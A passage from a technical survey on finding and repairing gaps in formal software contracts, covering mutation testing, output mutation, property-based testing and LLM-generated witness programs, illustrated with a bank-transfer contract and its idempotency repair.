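These figures show that the contracts are probably true of the code, but not that they say much about it. The contract "true" passes every fuzz test, and 5.84% of the valid BDE contracts and 16.94% of the valid BlazingMQ contracts amounted to that. Spec-Agent does reject a contract written in a simpler logic than the function seems to need, but a complicated formula can still be empty. The paper itself gives an example. It translates "if p then q₁, else q₂" as

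(p ⇒ q₁) ∨ (¬p ⇒ q₂)

where ∨ means "or". Either p or ¬p is false, and an implication with a false premise is true, so the whole formula is always true. It needs "and" in place of "or". A version of C6 written this way would let the bank refuse everyone, and fuzzing the bank's program would never reveal the mistake.

### Changing the program

To look for missing clauses, a tool can damage the program on purpose and see whether the verifier notices. A copy of a program with one small deliberate change is called a mutant. Programmers have used mutants since the 1970s to judge test suites, since a good suite should fail when the code is wrong. Ji and Xu, in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, apply the idea to contracts with a tool called FAST. It works in three steps:

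1. FAST changes the program, for example by replacing + with −, altering a constant or swapping the branches of an "if".
2. The verifier checks the mutant against the original contract. If it accepts the mutant, the mutant has "survived".
3. FAST runs the project's existing tests on the survivor.

The tests serve as a check on the contract. They express the same requirements but were often written by different people, so they may include something the contract leaves out.

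| Result of the tests on a survivor | FAST's conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| A test fails | The contract has a gap by mistake |
| All tests pass, and they exercise the changed code | The contract leaves this freedom on purpose |
| All tests pass, but none exercises the changed code | Undecided, so a person has to look |

Suppose the bank's contract lacks C6, and FAST changes the program's check b[sender] ≥ n to b[sender] > n. The mutant refuses transfer(A, B, 5) when A holds exactly 5. The verifier accepts the mutant because a refusal that changes nothing obeys the other clauses. A test that empties an account would fail and expose the gap, but the mutant passes if the bank tests only smaller transfers.

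The fuzzing in FAST's name refers to how it generates programs. It doesn't search for an input on which the original and the mutant behave differently, and it relies on existing tests to show that a difference matters. DafnyCert's certificates of weakness do contain such an input, but a person or a test still has to determine whether either behaviour is wrong.

### Gaps in two verified systems

Ji and Xu first tried FAST on the Diem Payment Network, a payment system for a blockchain. The code had 404 places to change, few enough to try them all. Sixteen mutants survived. The tests failed on eight of these, four of them only after the developers extended their test set-up. Ji and Xu examined all 16 and confirmed 13 gaps, and the specifications were then corrected.

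In the most serious case, the mutant no longer increased an account's sequence number after a transaction, so an attacker could submit an old transaction again and the system might carry it out twice. The contract had no clause requiring the increase, just as the transfer contract has none about repeated requests, but a unit test did check the number.

The other three survivors were harmless. Two changed one factor of a transaction fee from 0 to 1. The fee is a price multiplied by a number of units, and the other factor was still 0, so the fee stayed at 0. The contract and the tests restrict only the fee itself, which is probably all they should restrict.

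The second system was s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It had 6,772 places to change, and each verification took tens of minutes, so FAST used an evolutionary search instead of trying everything. When the verifier rejects a mutant, it lists the errors. FAST keeps the mutant for further changes if the mutant removes some of its parent's errors without adding any, or if it causes an error that hasn't appeared before in the search. FAST prioritises mutants with few errors and few changes.

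After 72 hours, 348 mutants had survived. Ji and Xu examined 22 of them and confirmed 21 gaps. They gave priority to mutants that had failed a test, so this 95% rate can't be assumed to hold for all the survivors. Of the 22, 15 had failed a test, six changed code that no test exercised, and one used a freedom that the contract explicitly allowed.

One of those six reversed a check that a pointer was valid, so the program would crash whenever it reached the next line. Neither the proofs nor the tests detected this, although s2n is supposed to be free of memory errors.

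The evolutionary search contributed fairly little. Of the survivors, 327 each needed just one change made in one attempt, and only 21 needed several attempts or several changes. In Diem, trying every pair of changes revealed nothing new. Ji and Xu think that combined changes will matter more in large programs, where they found some changes that survived only in combination.

In *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, a thesis that includes the same work, Ji (2023) warns that people may stop worrying about a program's security once they hear that it is formally verified. The 34 gaps are a good reason to keep worrying, since specialists in formal methods had written both sets of specifications.

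### Many mutants, few gaps

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives a better idea than FAST's two case studies of how much work the method creates when applied to many programs. Its tool makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs. Thirty come from tools for other languages, and the other ten are based on bug fixes in public Dafny projects.

They generated 118,458 mutants of 794 programs and had Dafny verify each one against the original contract:

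| Result | Mutants |
| --- | --- |
| Dafny rejected the mutant | 76,517 |
| The mutant survived | 30,459 |
| The change didn't produce a valid program | 10,996 |
| Dafny ran out of time | 486 |

Many survivors were in methods without a postcondition, where survival says little. That left 11,035 in methods with one, which was too many to read. The researchers therefore picked 24 files at random and examined the 284 such survivors in them:

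- 77 pointed to a weak contract
- 157 behaved exactly like the original program
- 50 were inconclusive

All 77 pointed to the same five weak contracts. One was for a method that inserts a value into a search tree. It required the result to be a valid search tree but not to contain the new value, so a method that did nothing would have satisfied it. Another, for a method that finds the elements common to two arrays, always accepts an empty list. Amaral and colleagues deleted the lines that add elements to the result, and Dafny still accepted the program.

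A mutant that behaves exactly like the original is called an equivalent mutant, and it reveals nothing about the contract. There was one in Diem, in code like this:

```
if amount >= balance: balance := 0
else: balance := balance - amount
```

Changing ≥ to > makes a difference only when the two numbers are equal, and balance − amount is then also 0. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike. *SpecSyn* (2026) avoids the problem by judging contracts only with mutants known to behave differently from the original.

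Reading the 284 survivors took one person eight hours, or about 1.7 minutes each. At that rate, reading all 11,035 would take more than 300 hours. Amaral and colleagues expect developers to run the tool on each piece of code as they write it, which would leave fewer survivors to read at a time. That seems reasonable, but they haven't tested it with developers.

### Changing the contract

A tool can also leave the program alone and change the contract. Suppose C3 said only that the sender's balance doesn't rise after a successful transfer:

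answer = ok ⇒ b′(sender) ≤ b(sender)

A tool could replace ≤ with < in the clause. The bank's program also satisfies this stricter version, because n is always above 0. The original clause therefore allowed more than the program does, and somebody should review that clause. The tool doesn't identify the correct requirement, which is that the sender should lose exactly n.

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) built such a tool for Dafny, called IronSpec. It makes small changes to a specification and discards any version that is no stricter than the original, since the existing proof would still cover it. It also discards vacuous versions. Dafny then checks the whole system again with each remaining version. If several pass, IronSpec shows the strictest, because they reveal everything the others would.

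The researchers change the specification because it is usually much shorter than the program, so there are fewer changes to try. A verifier can also often prove that one specification is at least as strict as another, which lets the tool discard useless changes automatically.

IronSpec also has a sanity checker, which looks for parts of the input or output that no postcondition mentions. It also lets a developer write a small proof about a specific case, for example that the sorting contract rejects [42, 500] as the result of sorting [42, 1, 500]. If the proof fails, the developer tries to prove the opposite, which would confirm that the contract accepts a wrong answer.

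Goldweber and colleagues found ten mistakes in the specifications of six real verified systems:

| What gave the first hint | Mistakes |
| --- | --- |
| The sanity checker | 5 |
| Proofs about specific cases | 3 |
| Changes to the specification | 2 |

The sanity checker, which has only about 300 lines of code, found half of them. Two were in a verified encryption library from Amazon Web Services, whose contract would have accepted an encryption method that returns a single zero byte for every message. Changing the specification exposed two mistakes. One was in a file server called daisy-nfsd, whose specification allowed some operations to return an error every time, a gap its developers already knew about. The bank would have the same gap without C6.

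The sanity checker wouldn't have flagged a missing C6, though, because the other clauses together mention every part of the input and output: the answer, the balances and all three arguments.

The three mistakes found through specific cases were all in QBFT, a protocol that keeps a blockchain consistent even if some participants cheat. The specification gave cheaters too little power in one respect and too much in two others. These mistakes concealed each other, and when the researchers corrected the first, the proof that the blockchain stays consistent failed.

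Across all the specifications, 61 changed versions survived, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 to be false alarms. All 13 were among the 25 survivors from real systems, a proportion similar to MutDafny's 157 equivalent mutants out of 284. The overall rate is lower because the other 36 survivors came from small examples, most of which contained deliberate mistakes. The advantage in practice was having only 25 survivors from the real systems for a person to read, instead of thousands.

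### Changing the output

An even simpler method doesn't need a program. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, starts from test cases, each of which has an input and a correct output. The contract should accept every correct output. The tool then changes each output in up to five ways, and the contract should reject the results. The share that it rejects is its completeness score:

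score = wrong outputs rejected ÷ wrong outputs tried

This method is called output mutation. Lahiri's main example is again the contract for the elements common to two arrays. One test has the arrays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, and the correct output is 4, 5. The faulty clause requires this of every number x:

x is in the result ⇒ x is in both arrays

The contract correctly accepts the result 4, 5 and rejects 6, which is missing from the second array. But it also accepts 4 alone and 5 alone, because the clause doesn't require shared numbers to appear in the result. The contract scored 0.6. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ fixes the mistake. The contract then rejects 4 alone, because 5 is in both arrays but not in the result.

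If a contract accepts a wrong output, a wrong program can satisfy the contract. For example, a program that returns 4 for these two arrays and the correct answer for all others would satisfy the contract above, so there is no need to search for a mutant that behaves this way.

Lahiri checked 64 contracts for simple Dafny programs. People had already labelled each contract weak or strong, and with a few exceptions, the strong ones scored above 0.66 and the weak ones below. At least three contracts labelled strong were too weak. One of them, for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference.

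Lahiri's tool checks whether a contract rejects an output by using Dafny to try to prove that the output meets the contract. If the proof fails, the tool treats the output as rejected. But Dafny can fail to prove true statements, which would make a contract look stronger than it is. Lahiri thinks this is rare here, because the tool first requires Dafny to succeed on the correct output, and the two proofs are nearly identical.

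Later work often evaluates the contract directly instead of proving anything. In Verus-SpecBench, Agarwal and colleagues ran contracts on correct and incorrect answers. The VeriContest benchmark's Post2Exe tool also runs postconditions on correct and incorrect outputs.

### Testing Lean contracts at random

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* brings output mutation to Lean through property-based testing, in which a tool generates many random inputs and checks a stated property on each. For every test case, the tool checks that the input meets the precondition, that the correct output meets the postcondition, and that no other output does. It tests the last condition with random outputs and with small variations of the correct one, made by swapping true and false, adding a small amount to a number, or inserting or deleting a list element.

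One contract was for a function that reports whether a list was in order before somebody rotated it, as in 3, 4, 1, 2. It had the same flaw as Lahiri's example:

result = true ⇒ the list is a rotated ordered list

For the list 1, 2, 3, the correct answer is "true". The tool tried "false", and the contract allowed it, so a function that always returned "false" would have satisfied the contract.

Some contracts are hard to evaluate because they include a claim that something exists. To show that such a claim is false, a tool would have to try every possibility. The researchers' tool looks in the claim for a limit on the possibilities. For example, if the claim is that some position i in the list holds a negative number, i must be less than the length of the list, so the tool can check each position.

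The researchers applied these tests to the human-written reference contracts of two Lean benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER:

| Benchmark | Contracts | Problems found | Postconditions that were too weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERINA | 189 | 16 | 12 |
| CLEVER | 161 | 18 | 16 |
| Both | 350 | 34 | 28 |

About 10% of the entries had a problem, and 8% had a postcondition that was too weak. Testing found 31 of the 34 problems in less than a day on a laptop, without AI. The researchers found the other three by using an AI prover to compare VERINA's contracts with newly generated ones. That comparison took about eight hours, whereas testing found 13 of VERINA's 16 problems in nine minutes.

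They had also tried Lahiri's approach of proving that each test case meets the contract, but in Lean even simple proofs of this kind required too many resources. A 2026 post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing*, likewise reports that random testing is surprisingly better than symbolic methods at finding faults in AI-written Lean contracts.

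The tests assume that each input has only one correct output, so they would wrongly report a fault in a contract that is meant to allow several.

### Writing wrong programs on purpose

Small changes to an output can miss an obvious gap. Suppose the bank's contract lacks C4, the clause that protects the third account. After transfer(A, B, 2), the balances should be 3, 5 and 0. A tool that changes one balance at a time will never find the gap, because every such change alters the total and violates C1. The contract would get a perfect score. To expose the gap, the tool has to change two balances together, for example to 3, 3 and 2, which is the result if a program paid C instead of B.

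*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to produce wrong outputs that a contract accepts. Several models first write contracts for a task. Another model then writes programs that exploit weaknesses in these contracts. The system runs the programs and keeps an output if it differs from the correct one and a generated contract accepts it. If the model can't find a weakness, the system removes clauses from the reference contract to create one.

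For a function that sorts a list, the wrong programs included one that returns an empty list, one that fills the list with zeros and one that reverses it. Which wrong programs are exposed depends on the input. The input 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 exposed six of the seven, but not the one that reverses the list, because reversing this input gives the correct answer.

Bai and colleagues used the method to enlarge VERINA's tests. The average number of wrong outputs per task rose from about 13 to 1,114, and the number of correct ones from 6 to 370. GPT-5.5's contracts passed the original tests for 68.78% of the tasks and the enlarged tests for 44.44%. The pass rate for its programs fell much less, from 96.83% to 86.24%.

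This is strong evidence that the original tests were too lenient on contracts. The comparison doesn't establish the researchers' further conclusion that writing contracts is fundamentally harder for models than writing code, because they designed the new wrong outputs so that AI-written contracts would accept them but tested the programs only on a larger number of ordinary inputs. The larger set also contains more correct outputs and more invalid inputs, so some contracts may have failed for reasons other than a missing clause.

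### What these searches miss

Each of these methods relies on something outside the contract, such as tests or reference programs, that can also be wrong. In three of Lahiri's cases, a good contract failed because of a mistake in a test. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. VeriScale depends on VERINA's reference programs and preconditions in the same way. FAST can assess a gap only if the tests cover it, and tests based on incomplete requirements may omit the same rule as the contract. If nobody at the bank has thought about repeated requests, neither the contract nor the tests will cover them.

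Searches also miss behaviour that depends on rare inputs. Suppose C6 made an exception for one 64-bit amount, and a program gave away the sender's money whenever somebody requested that amount. A random test would have about one chance in 18 billion billion of trying it. Ji and Xu point out that a malicious developer could use a gap in the contract to hide code.

Testing can also miss ordinary mistakes. The system in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* wrote three incorrect contracts that were too strict in unusual cases. One of them applied an input limit to the output as well. All the generated test cases stayed within that limit, so the tests did not reveal the error.

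Some gaps in the contract stay hidden because the verifier rejects a mutant for a reason unrelated to the contract. The proof of a program with a loop depends on a loop invariant written for the original code. A mutant may obey the contract but no longer satisfy that invariant. The verifier then rejects the mutant, so the contract appears to forbid behaviour that it permits.

A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the contract is complete. On s2n, FAST found fewer and fewer new survivors over time, but that may only mean it was running out of changes of the kinds it can make. Random testing reported problems in 18 of CLEVER's 161 entries, whereas the audit by Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80. The testing did not flag problem 72, whose contract is satisfied by a function that always returns "false".

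## Turning a found gap into a stronger contract

When someone finds a wrong program that a contract accepts, the natural reaction is to fix the program. The contract then still has its gap, and the next program an AI writes can have the same fault. To close the gap, a team has to repair the contract:

1. Keep the witness (the wrong program, input or sequence of calls) exactly as it is, with the version of the contract that accepted it.
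2. Decide whether its behaviour is wrong or merely unexpected.
3. State the general rule that it breaks.
4. Add that rule to the contract as a clause.
5. Check that the new contract rejects the witness and still accepts a good program.
6. Prove again that the contract is consistent and sufficient.

People can easily tighten a contract without first deciding whether the behaviour it allowed is wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can fix real software bugs and prove their fixes correct. AI agents looked for gaps in its specifications by writing programs that a specification might wrongly accept. They submitted 20 for one bug in the web framework Django. One program that passed verification also passed the task's hidden tests, so it was a correct fix that just looked different from the reference, and a clause excluding it would have made the specification worse.

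### Sending the same transfer twice

Like IronFleet's specification, the transfer contract has a gap that lets a retried request take effect twice. If a client gets no reply to transfer(A, B, 2) and sends it again, A ends with 1 unit instead of 3, although both calls obey C1 to C6. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes this problem for web services in general. The client doesn't know whether the server completed the request or whether it is safe to try again.

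The witness here is the pair of calls, and its behaviour is wrong because the client wanted to pay once. But another client could send the same two requests to make two separate payments of 2 units.

A clause that forbids transfer(A, B, 2) twice in a row would therefore be a bad repair. It would reject the witness, but it would also block the second of two genuine, identical payments, and the bank could still charge A twice for a retried transfer to C. The general rule is that sending a request several times has the same effect as sending it once. The contract can't express this rule yet, because nothing in it distinguishes a retry from a new request.

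C1 to C6 already permit exactly one result for each call, so adding a clause about answers and balances couldn't fix this. It would either change nothing or leave some call with no permitted result. DafnyCert's two-call test can't find the problem either, because it compares two calls that start from the same state, whereas a retry starts from the state the original request left.

The repair has to give the contract something new to refer to. Each request now carries an identifier k, which the client chooses and reuses for retries. The bank's state gains a log, where L(k) is the answer recorded for k, or "none" if k is new. A first version of C7 says that a repeated identifier gets the old answer and changes nothing:

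L(k) ≠ none ⇒ (answer = L(k) ∧ L′ = L ∧ ∀x: b′(x) = b(x))

The last two steps of the procedure reveal two faults in this version. The contract is now inconsistent. When the client retries transfer(A, B, 2), C7 keeps A's balance at 3, but C3 requires A to lose another 2 units. C6 can also conflict with C7. If A sends all 5 units to B and the client retries the transfer, C7 requires the recorded answer, "ok", but C6 requires "refused" because A now holds 0. C3 and C6 should therefore apply only to new identifiers.

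The new contract also fails to exclude the double payment. Nothing requires the bank to write to the log. If a program never does, every identifier counts as new and A still pays twice. C7 needs a second part:

| Clause | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C3 | On "ok" for a new identifier, the sender loses n | (L(k) = none ∧ answer = ok) ⇒ b′(sender) = b(sender) − n |
| C6 | For a new identifier, the answer is "ok" exactly when the accounts differ and the sender holds at least n | L(k) = none ⇒ (answer = ok ⇔ (sender ≠ receiver ∧ b(sender) ≥ n)) |
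| C7, repeated identifier | The bank gives the old answer and changes nothing | L(k) ≠ none ⇒ (answer = L(k) ∧ L′ = L ∧ ∀x: b′(x) = b(x)) |
| C7, new identifier | The log records the answer and keeps its other entries | L(k) = none ⇒ (L′(k) = answer ∧ ∀j ≠ k: L′(j) = L(j)) |

The contract now rejects the witness. After the original request, the log must contain "ok" for k, so the retry must return "ok" and leave the balances at 3, 5 and 0. This program obeys the contract:

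```
transfer(k, sender, receiver, n):
  if log[k] ≠ none: return log[k]
  answer := refused
  if sender ≠ receiver and b[sender] ≥ n:
    b[sender]   := b[sender] − n
    b[receiver] := b[receiver] + n
    answer := ok
  log[k] := answer
  return answer
```

The proof of consistency has two cases. For a repeated identifier, the program changes nothing and returns the recorded answer, as C7 requires. C3 and C6 don't apply, and the other clauses hold because the balances stay the same. For a new identifier, the earlier proof still covers C1 to C6, and the line that writes to the log satisfies C7.

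The contract still permits exactly one result per call. For a repeated identifier, C7 determines the entire result. For a new identifier, the earlier argument shows that only one answer and one set of balances are possible, and C7 determines the log.

We can now prove the general rule for every sequence of calls. Once the log holds an answer for k, no later call can change that entry, because a call with a repeated identifier leaves the log unchanged and a call with a new one adds only its own entry. So the money moves at most once, however many retries there are, even if other transfers happen in between.

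*SWE-Proof* describes another repair, made after two wrong programs passed verification by using information that a real program could get only through an extra query. The repair restructured the specification so that a program could no longer contain the step that read this information.

### Questions that C7 raises

C7 requires the bank to remember every identifier forever, which real payment services don't promise. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of its interface can remove identifiers once they are at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request that reuses one as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. A client that retries too late can pay twice. To describe such a limit, the bank's contract would need a clock and a promised storage period, and clients would have to stop retrying before the period ends. The draft by Jena and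 colleagues requires services to publish any such limit.

Clients can also reuse an identifier by mistake. Suppose A pays 2 units to B and then uses the same identifier to send 1 unit to C. C7 requires the bank to answer "ok" without paying C. Stripe avoids this by comparing the details of the two requests and returning an error if they differ. The bank could do the same if its log stored the whole request and the contract allowed a third answer, "mismatch".

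An old answer may also be out of date. Suppose B tries to send 4 units while holding only 3, and the bank refuses. A then pays B 2 units. If B retries with the same identifier, C7 still requires "refused", although B now holds 5. Amazon's cloud guidance page, *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, recommends returning the response from the first completed request even if the state has changed. The second version of Stripe's interface instead retries failed work where possible and returns an updated response. Either rule can belong in a sensible contract, but client software written for one may not work with the other.

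The contract must also specify where an identifier applies. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* explains that an identifier for a request to start servers applies only within one geographical region. If a client sends the same request to another region, Amazon starts more servers there. Two clients of the bank could also pick the same identifier, and one would then receive the other's answer. Jena and colleagues recommend combining a random identifier with something that identifies the client.

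Under the draft, the server should also return a conflict error if a retry arrives while the original request is still running. The transfer contract can't describe this case because it still covers only calls that run one at a time and finish. It doesn't cover crashes either. If the power fails after the bank has moved the money but before it has written to the log, a retry will move the money again.

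### Finding the witness before repairing anything

An AI agent can search for witnesses, but it needs to find a program that fails the tests, and models usually treat a failed test as something to fix. Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, tested whether the feedback from compilers, verifiers and tests that helps an agent write correct code hinders this search.

Agrawal took 12 short functions with contracts for Verus, the Rust verifier, and removed one postcondition from each contract. Some of the removed clauses required the largest or smallest valid result. For seven functions, the weakened contract no longer restricted the output at all. Four models then tried to write programs that obeyed the weakened contracts but did the wrong thing. A program counted as a certified witness if it met four conditions:

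- it compiled and ran
- Verus accepted it under the weakened contract
- Verus rejected it under the restored contract
- it gave a wrong answer on at least one official test case

The wrong answer matters because Verus can also reject a correct program when it fails to find a proof.

Each episode consisted of three attempts, from which a program selected the most promising candidate. With three episodes for each function and model, every method had 144 episodes. The prompts always asked for a wrong program, but the methods differed in what the model saw after its first attempt:

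| What the model saw on later attempts | Episodes with a certified witness |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing from earlier attempts | 85 (59.0%) |
| Its previous program, with all results marked "not evaluated" | 71 (49.3%) |
| Its previous program, with the real results | 39 (27.1%) |
| Its previous program, with a request to assess it | 34 (23.6%) |

Searching without feedback beat searching with real feedback by 31.9 points overall, and did better for all four models and on 11 of the 12 functions. The "not evaluated" condition, a control, shows that 22.2 of those points came from the content of the feedback and the other 9.7 from building on an earlier attempt instead of starting afresh. Feedback also led to more syntax errors, but a gap of 27.1 points remained after a program had repaired the syntax.

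"Erases" in the paper's title is a little too strong for this result. Feedback seems to have made the later attempts almost useless. The first attempt used the same prompt with or without feedback. In the episodes without feedback, that attempt alone produced a certified witness 26.4% of the time, while three attempts with real feedback reached only 27.1%. The selection covered all three attempts, so a model that corrected its wrong program would not normally have lost a witness it had already found, though a system that keeps only its latest program could lose more.

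Agrawal also measured how much the witnesses help with repairs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote three programs for each of 16 functions, including the original 12. With the weakened contracts, Verus accepted 42 of the 48 programs, but only 14 still passed after Agrawal restored the missing clauses. The model had seen a description of each task and some of its tests, but these often didn't make up for the gap in the contract.

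A model then repaired each weakened contract. It received the task description, a candidate witness and a test that the witness failed. The prompt asked for the smallest change that would reject this and similar wrong behaviour while still accepting correct programs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 48 new programs for each set of contracts:

| Contracts | Successful programs |
| --- | --- |
| Weakened | 14 (29.2%) |
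| Repaired with candidates found with feedback | 30 (62.5%) |
| Repaired with witnesses found without feedback | 37 (77.1%) |
| Repaired with witnesses from a second search without feedback, saved unchanged before the repair | 39 (81.3%) |
| Original, complete contracts | 44 (91.7%) |

Both searches without feedback led to better repairs, partly because the search with feedback found at most one certified witness for three of the functions, so the repair had to use the best available candidate. Agrawal recommends freezing the witness before any repair begins, but the results don't show that this step helps by itself. The contracts repaired with frozen witnesses led to only two more successful programs than those from the other search without feedback.

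The effect did not reproduce in Dafny or Lean. In Dafny, the strongest models almost always succeeded, and Qwen3-Coder did slightly better with feedback (23 of 24 attempts, against 21 without it). In Lean, the search succeeded in 14 of 48 cases with feedback and 12 without it. Agrawal suggests that Rust's strict rules may give models more to correct, but did not test this. The evidence is therefore good for short functions in Verus but weak for other settings. Saving a copy of the wrong program is still worthwhile in any setting, because it takes almost no effort.

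### Fixing one crash or the general rule

A bug report usually shows one place where something went wrong, and a narrow repair may fix only that place. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from gpsd, a program that processes data from GPS receivers.

In CODE-AUGUR, an AI agent searches code for security bugs. Whenever the agent judges code to be safe, it writes the assumption behind that judgement as an assertion, a condition the program checks as it runs. A fuzzer then searches for an input that breaks the assertion. If it finds one, a language model decides whether the code has a bug or the assertion is too strict. If the assertion is too strict, the agent revises it.

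In gpsd, the agent asserted that the number of visible satellites is at most 184, the size of the array that stores them. The fuzzer broke this assertion, because a malicious packet can report 256 satellites. Luo and colleagues compared the assertion with gpsd's repair history. Within a day of a report of a faulty read in one function, the developers limited the loop in that function. But more than ten other pieces of code copied the number straight from incoming packets, so the assertion could still fail. The developers fixed that code over the following four months.

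Later, a valid input broke the assertion. One kind of receiver reports up to 230 satellites, so the limit was too low, and the developers enlarged the array. If they had enforced the old limit instead, gpsd would have discarded valid data.

Luo and colleagues worked this out in hindsight, so it shows only how the assertion could have helped. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 117 bugs using Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 80 for the coding agent Claude Code using the same model. Broken assertions led directly to 45 of the 117. The system might have found some of those 45 without assertions, but the researchers recorded only how it found each bug and did not test a version without them. The system also found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them.

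### Repairs that start from a failed proof

A failed proof can also lead to a better contract. ACCORD, the system in *Function Contracts and Beyond* whose proof-writing stage is PROVE, uses failed proofs to revise contracts for C libraries. For example, the first contract for a function that counts the items in a list didn't limit the list's length. The proof got stuck at the line that adds 1 to the count, because the count for a very long list would exceed the largest number its integer type can hold. ACCORD's revised precondition limits the list to 2,147,483,647 items.

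That repair exposed a gap in another contract. The contract for the function that adds an item to a list guaranteed only that some list would exist afterwards. The code met this contract, but the contract left the new list's length unspecified, so a proof about calling code couldn't establish that counting the items was allowed. The stronger postcondition requires the result to be the old list with the new item at the front.

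Adding a precondition can also hide a bug. In code for SLH-DSA, a digital signature scheme, ACCORD generated a precondition that clients must choose an algorithm before they supply random data. The function's proof didn't need this condition. A human reviewer asked what it excluded, and this revealed a real bug. A client could supply zero bytes, then choose an algorithm that needs 16, and the program would read past the end of the data. The developers have since fixed the bug.

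The bank could make the same mistake with retries. If it added the precondition "k is new" instead of C7, the contract would promise nothing about retries. The double payment would no longer count as a violation, but A would still pay twice. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) makes the same point about software checkers in general, that a counterexample disappearing proves nothing by itself. An added clause must exclude the counterexample, leave some allowed starting state, and keep every other counterexample that could really occur.

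ACCORD guards against such mistakes by requiring an explanation of which intended uses a new precondition excludes, and a person reviews that explanation. For a library, ACCORD also has to construct a legal sequence of calls that uses every function, so a contract can't pass by forbidding everything. Reviewers can still miss an omission or an unjustified restriction. ACCORD proved memory safety for 259 functions in seven programs and libraries, using up to 2,695 hours of machine time and about 26 hours of human review.

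### Rewarding contracts that reject wrong outputs

Huang and colleagues use wrong outputs to train models to write stricter contracts. Their method, SpecRL, gives a model a Dafny program without its contract or loop invariants, and the model writes both. The model earns up to half the reward for code that Dafny can read, compile and verify. If verification succeeds, the other half depends on the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects. SpecRL creates these wrong outputs by running the program on various inputs and changing the results.

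The test used a model with 7 billion parameters and 232 difficult programs that the model had not seen in this training. The share of the model's attempts that Dafny verified rose from about 5% to 10.4%, and the average share of wrong outputs that its contracts rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. These are large relative gains, but about nine in ten attempts still failed verification.

One of their examples shows how a clause can fit a few cases and miss the general rule. A function reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract restricts only the answer "true", so a function that always returns "false" satisfies it. A model trained with a different method, which rewarded contracts at least as strict as the reference, added a clause requiring "true" if the first item matches. This clause earned the full reward, but it did not cover the other positions and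 rejected only five of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with SpecRL wrote a clause covering every position, which rejected all eight.

A contract must also accept the right outputs, because the postcondition "false" rejects every wrong output simply by rejecting everything. Huang and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a smaller model without the reward for verification. The share of wrong outputs its contracts rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the model produced fewer verified programs than one without any SpecRL training.

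Contracts can also be too strict in less harmful ways. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, five of 188 generated contracts were stricter than necessary because the system favoured contracts that permit only one result. These contracts still allowed some correct programs but ruled out others that were also acceptable.

*BeSpec* (2026) checked 120 automatic repair runs with three models and found 55 improvements and 12 wrong fixes. Only one of the 12 runs with a wrong fix contained a requirement found to be false, so most of the mistakes probably arose when the model decided how to change the specification. That is a good reason to test a repaired contract on correct programs even when everyone agrees that the witness is wrong.

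### Contracts copied from faulty code

SpecRL treats the program's own outputs as correct. If the bank's program had ">" instead of "≥" in its balance check, SpecRL would count "ok" as a wrong answer to transfer(A, B, 5) and reward a contract for rejecting it, which would turn the bug into a requirement. Huang and colleagues say that their method measures how closely a contract describes the program, and can't recover an intention that the code doesn't express.

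*Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair* (2026) gives an example of this from a real bug. Its system, VibeRepair, has a language model describe in words what faulty code does, then corrects the description and generates new code from it. In one case, the code split the command-line option "-foo=bar" into "--foo" and "bar" without checking that an option named "--foo" existed. The first description contained the same mistake. The model then guessed what the programmer had intended, but its first patch failed the tests. It produced a working patch only after using the failed test to revise the description.

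In that case, the information that corrected the description came from outside the code. For the bank, it might come from a published rule, a test that empties an account, or a customer who complains about a refused payment.

### When to stop

There is no general rule for when a contract needs no more repairs. CODE-AUGUR stops when it runs out of time or money. SpecRL uses a language model to judge whether its set of wrong outputs is adequate, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even a contract that rejects every output in the set may be inaccurate.

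A proof that only one result is possible gives a clear stopping point, but only for the things the contract can refer to. C1 to C6 had reached that point before anyone considered retries. With C7, the contract reaches it again, but it still can't refer to the person making a request, so it doesn't stop anyone from spending A's money. Someone has to notice that omission before a tool can check a clause about it.

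A team has to decide how much more searching is worthwhile. It can keep the old witnesses and run them against every later version of the contract, because a repair for one problem can bring back another. For example, if the bank later keeps identifiers for a shorter time, the double payment may become possible again.
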